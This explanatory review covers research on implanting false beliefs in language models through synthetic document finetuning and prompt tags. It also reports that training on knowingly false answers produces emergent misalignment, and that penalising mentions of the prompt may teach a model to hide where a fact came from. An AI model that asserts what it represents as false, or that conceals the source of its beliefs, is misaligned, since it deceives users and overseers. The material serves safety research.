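| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

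A model that only repeats a sentence doesn't believe it in any useful sense. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured *belief depth* in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. A model taught that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps the claim after an instruction to reason from first principles, or through four turns of argument with another model.
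- **Internal representation:** whether linear probes classify the claim as true.

Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three, except with egregious claims. The model finetuned on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Prompting a model to believe a claim also affected its answers on related tasks, but the model often stopped endorsing the claim when challenged. Asking a finetuned reasoning model to think for longer made little difference.

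A stricter probe could still tell most of the implanted claims from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, then searched for a single direction that would separate truths from falsehoods on topics the probe hadn't seen. The probe missed all the false claims about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The training method may have left traces in the claims it did catch, since the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

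Slocum and colleagues had also tried labelling every document, with a sentence at the top stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both labels lowered belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

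The apparent reliability of the source also had little effect. Belief stayed about the same whether the researchers rewrote the documents to include well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Mayne and colleagues' warnings were longer, yet they failed to stop models from learning even the implausible claim that the Queen wrote a Python textbook. Differences between the models may explain this, as may changes to how the documents were written. Mayne and colleagues report that their changes seemed to make implantation more effective, but they describe the evidence as anecdotal. The claim about the Queen, though very odd, also wouldn't break a law of nature.

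### Why an instruction to pretend can work

Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did stop the model from learning the claims as true. They trained it on conversations between a user and an assistant instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt, a set of instructions to the model, that described the false world, labelled it false and included an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt after training, the model no longer treated the claims in any category as true.

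The instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of documents, where it completely blocked belief only in the egregious claims and weakened belief in the others on one of the tests. In conversations where the information was labelled false but there was no instruction to pretend, belief fell only for the egregious claims.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model play a role, and that training then changes how it plays that role but not its ordinary answers. The role-play experiments with Darwin make this plausible, since models finetuned on a persona gave up its errors fairly easily. An instruction inside a document is less likely to make the model play a role, because the model is then continuing a text rather than acting as an assistant.

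Another possible explanation, which does not depend on a role, is that the system prompt described the false world, so the model could read the claims there instead of storing them in its weights. This explanation works only if the model was not also trained to predict the prompt. When the description is at the top of an ordinary training document, the model learns to predict it along with the rest of the text.

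Mayne and colleagues describe a short experiment, left out of their paper, that supports this second explanation. They put a paragraph about the claim in the user's message and computed the loss only on the assistant's reply, which was an entire document of the usual kind. The model did not pick up the belief at all.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training one model with the instruction to pretend but no description of the false world, and another with the description but no instruction. If only the model given the description resisted learning the claims, the instruction to pretend would be unnecessary.

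### Treating any fact in a tag as real

The same arrangement can serve the opposite purpose. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted a single model that would believe any fact a researcher put in a special tag, without new training for each fact. Safety researchers could use such a model to test how an AI system behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it.

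They placed a false fact in the tag, followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true, and trained the model to predict only the document. They repeated this for many facts, and added some true facts and ordinary conversations. They then gave the model a new false fact in the tag.

An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about facts the model had never seen, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Since these facts were new to the model, it had evidently learned a general rule for reading the tag.

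The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, determined whether the facts also entered the weights. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, and all three made the model follow a fact in the tag. When the tag was absent, the model stopped believing the fact at the lowest rate but still believed it at the two higher rates. Putting a claim in the prompt therefore doesn't always keep it out of the weights.

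The researchers also looked for internal signs that the model rejected the facts. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they would tend to produce at the end. At the close of the tag, they counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest at each layer. For false facts, the average count fell from 0.534 in the original model to 0.013 in the trained model, so training had almost removed this sign of disbelief. For true facts, the averages were 0.007 and 0.010.

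But the belief was less robust than after synthetic document finetuning on a single fact, especially when users objected. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of the facts, but it avoided mentioning the prompt at most 20 percent of the time, so it was mostly following the tag. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the smaller model's belief scores, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have taught the model to hide where a fact came from.

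### Whether invented things start to seem real

Training a model to accept one falsehood might make it worse at recognising others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and computed

p(*e*) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

for each entity *e*. The *reality separation* is the average for real entities minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. Some of the fictional entities were famous, such as Hogwarts. The researchers invented others, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite.

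| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented entities | Average p(*e*), invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained to use the tag | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The second row averages 25 models, each trained on a different fact. These models still classed Hogwarts as fictional, but on average they gave invented entities a 34 percent chance of being real. The probabilities they gave real entities did not fall, so training had biased them towards rating things as real rather than making them generally less able to tell real from invented. The model trained to use the tag showed much less of this bias despite training on about a thousand facts, probably because the tag marked where the unusual facts applied and the extra training data preserved its ordinary answers.

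Models did better with familiar fiction than with names that were new to them, as they also did when Dies and colleagues put lists of statements in a prompt.

### Training a model to state what it doesn't believe

Even if a model doesn't learn a false claim, training on it may cause other harm. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers contained nothing overtly harmful, but training on them led to emergent misalignment. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers was 4 percent after training on slightly wrong solutions and more than 60 percent after training on absurd ones.

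They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the original model clearly knew. For each fact, they used two different system prompts to generate false answers to the same kinds of question:

- The *instructed-false* prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. For example, it had to base its answers on the false claim that Remain won the 2016 Brexit referendum, and never acknowledge that this was false.
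- The *immersive-false* prompt described a world in which the false claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

The researchers removed both prompts before training, so the finetuned models saw only questions and answers. They measured what was left of the original belief with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / *s*

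Here *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive value means the model still represents the true version as more likely.

Models trained on the instructed-false answers were more misaligned than those trained on the immersive-false answers for all 12 facts on one set of questions, and for 11 on another, with a tie on the twelfth. Within the instructed-false group, the more of a model's original belief survived training, the more misaligned the model was (r = 0.96 and 0.77). Most of the models trained on the immersive-false answers had come to represent the false claim as true, and these were less misaligned.

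Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the bad behaviour is caused by a conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true. A model that learns to assert what it still represents as false may learn to be dishonest more generally. This conflict doesn't arise if the model comes to represent the false world as real.

The comparison can't establish this, because the two prompts may also have changed the tone of the answers. A simple word-counting classifier told the two sets of answers apart 89 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of the time on a fact it hadn't seen. The immersive models were also less misaligned than instructed ones with the same surviving belief, so something besides belief must matter.

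The evidence from the first experiment is also mixed. After training on answers that were more wrong, the finetuned models still preferred the true answer in multiple-choice questions, but the truth probe separated wrong answers from true ones less clearly. In the experiment with single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe separated the two most clearly. The two experiments therefore support the same explanation only if researchers measure belief differently in each.

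The researchers didn't test whether synthetic document finetuning has this side effect. Still, the result gives developers a reason to check more than a model's answers when they update a fact. Both sets of models stated the false version, and two content filters flagged at most about 2 percent of either kind of training data.

### Why novels don't seem to have the same effect

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, includes many novels, yet models treat Hogwarts as fictional. If labelling a claim false or fictional in finetuning has so little effect, it isn't obvious how they learn to do this. Readers raised this objection when Mayne and colleagues presented their results online, and the discussion produced several possible answers.

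The best-supported explanation for why models don't believe all the fiction they train on is that other documents contradict it. Mayne and colleagues pointed out that many documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't have to work out from the novels alone that he is fictional. They had also trained models on an even mix of documents that supported a false claim and documents that denied it in the same sentence that stated it. One of them recalled that belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. This result isn't in the paper, but the formal experiment with corrections supports the same conclusion.

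False claims also take hold more easily when the model gave them a higher probability before training. Slocum and colleagues found that this prior probability accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well claims took hold on most of their tests. A model should therefore be less likely to learn wizards and dragons as fact than the ordinary details of a realistic novel, such as an invented treaty or a minor official. Harry Potter is an easy case because his world is implausible and many other texts call it fiction.

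There is much less evidence on genre cues. A label stating that a document is fiction didn't help, but a real novel has a narrator, dialogue and often a setting that readers recognise from other stories. One of the researchers finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents about a made-up magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model's reasoning often mentioned the earthquake but then treated it as fiction, for example as part of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents hardly changed how often this happened.

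He suggested, without much confidence, that a model needs a familiar fictional world to place a claim in, and that a bare denial doesn't supply one. He also thought the learning rate had probably been too low, so the model may never have fully learned the claim. A direct test would be to train models on the same invented event told as a news report, a realistic novel and a fantasy, with no other text about the event.

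Finetuning is also much narrower than pretraining, where documents about one claim are scattered among millions about other things. Slocum and colleagues partly tested the effect of this narrowness by mixing ordinary web pages into the finetuning data. The finetuned models then brought up the implanted claim less often in unrelated conversations, but they still believed it. This isn't surprising, because web pages about other subjects don't contradict a false claim about cakes, so training on them doesn't penalise a model for believing it.

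Other features of pretraining remain untested. Mayne and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which finetune a model through a small set of added weights. Changing the adapters' size within the available range made little difference, but they didn't train all the model's weights. They agreed that lower learning rates and documents spread throughout pretraining would be worth trying. They also suspect that the training that turns a model into an assistant helps it separate fact from fiction.

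Training data may also contain few documents that state a claim at length and surround it with denials, which would give models little chance to learn how to treat them. Mayne and colleagues tried to teach this by training on such documents about many claims, and on documents that coherently described the same claims as false. The results of this small experiment were mixed or negative.

Retracted scientific papers are the closest natural example, because a journal often leaves the text unchanged and adds a notice at the top. In rough early tests, the researchers found that some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified it as retracted when asked about the paper itself. They didn't pursue this, because the training data may also contain copies of the paper without the notice and articles discussing the retraction. They suggested searching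 OLMo's pretraining data for a case without these complications. The most informative case would be a plausible claim that appears only in fiction and that no other document denies.
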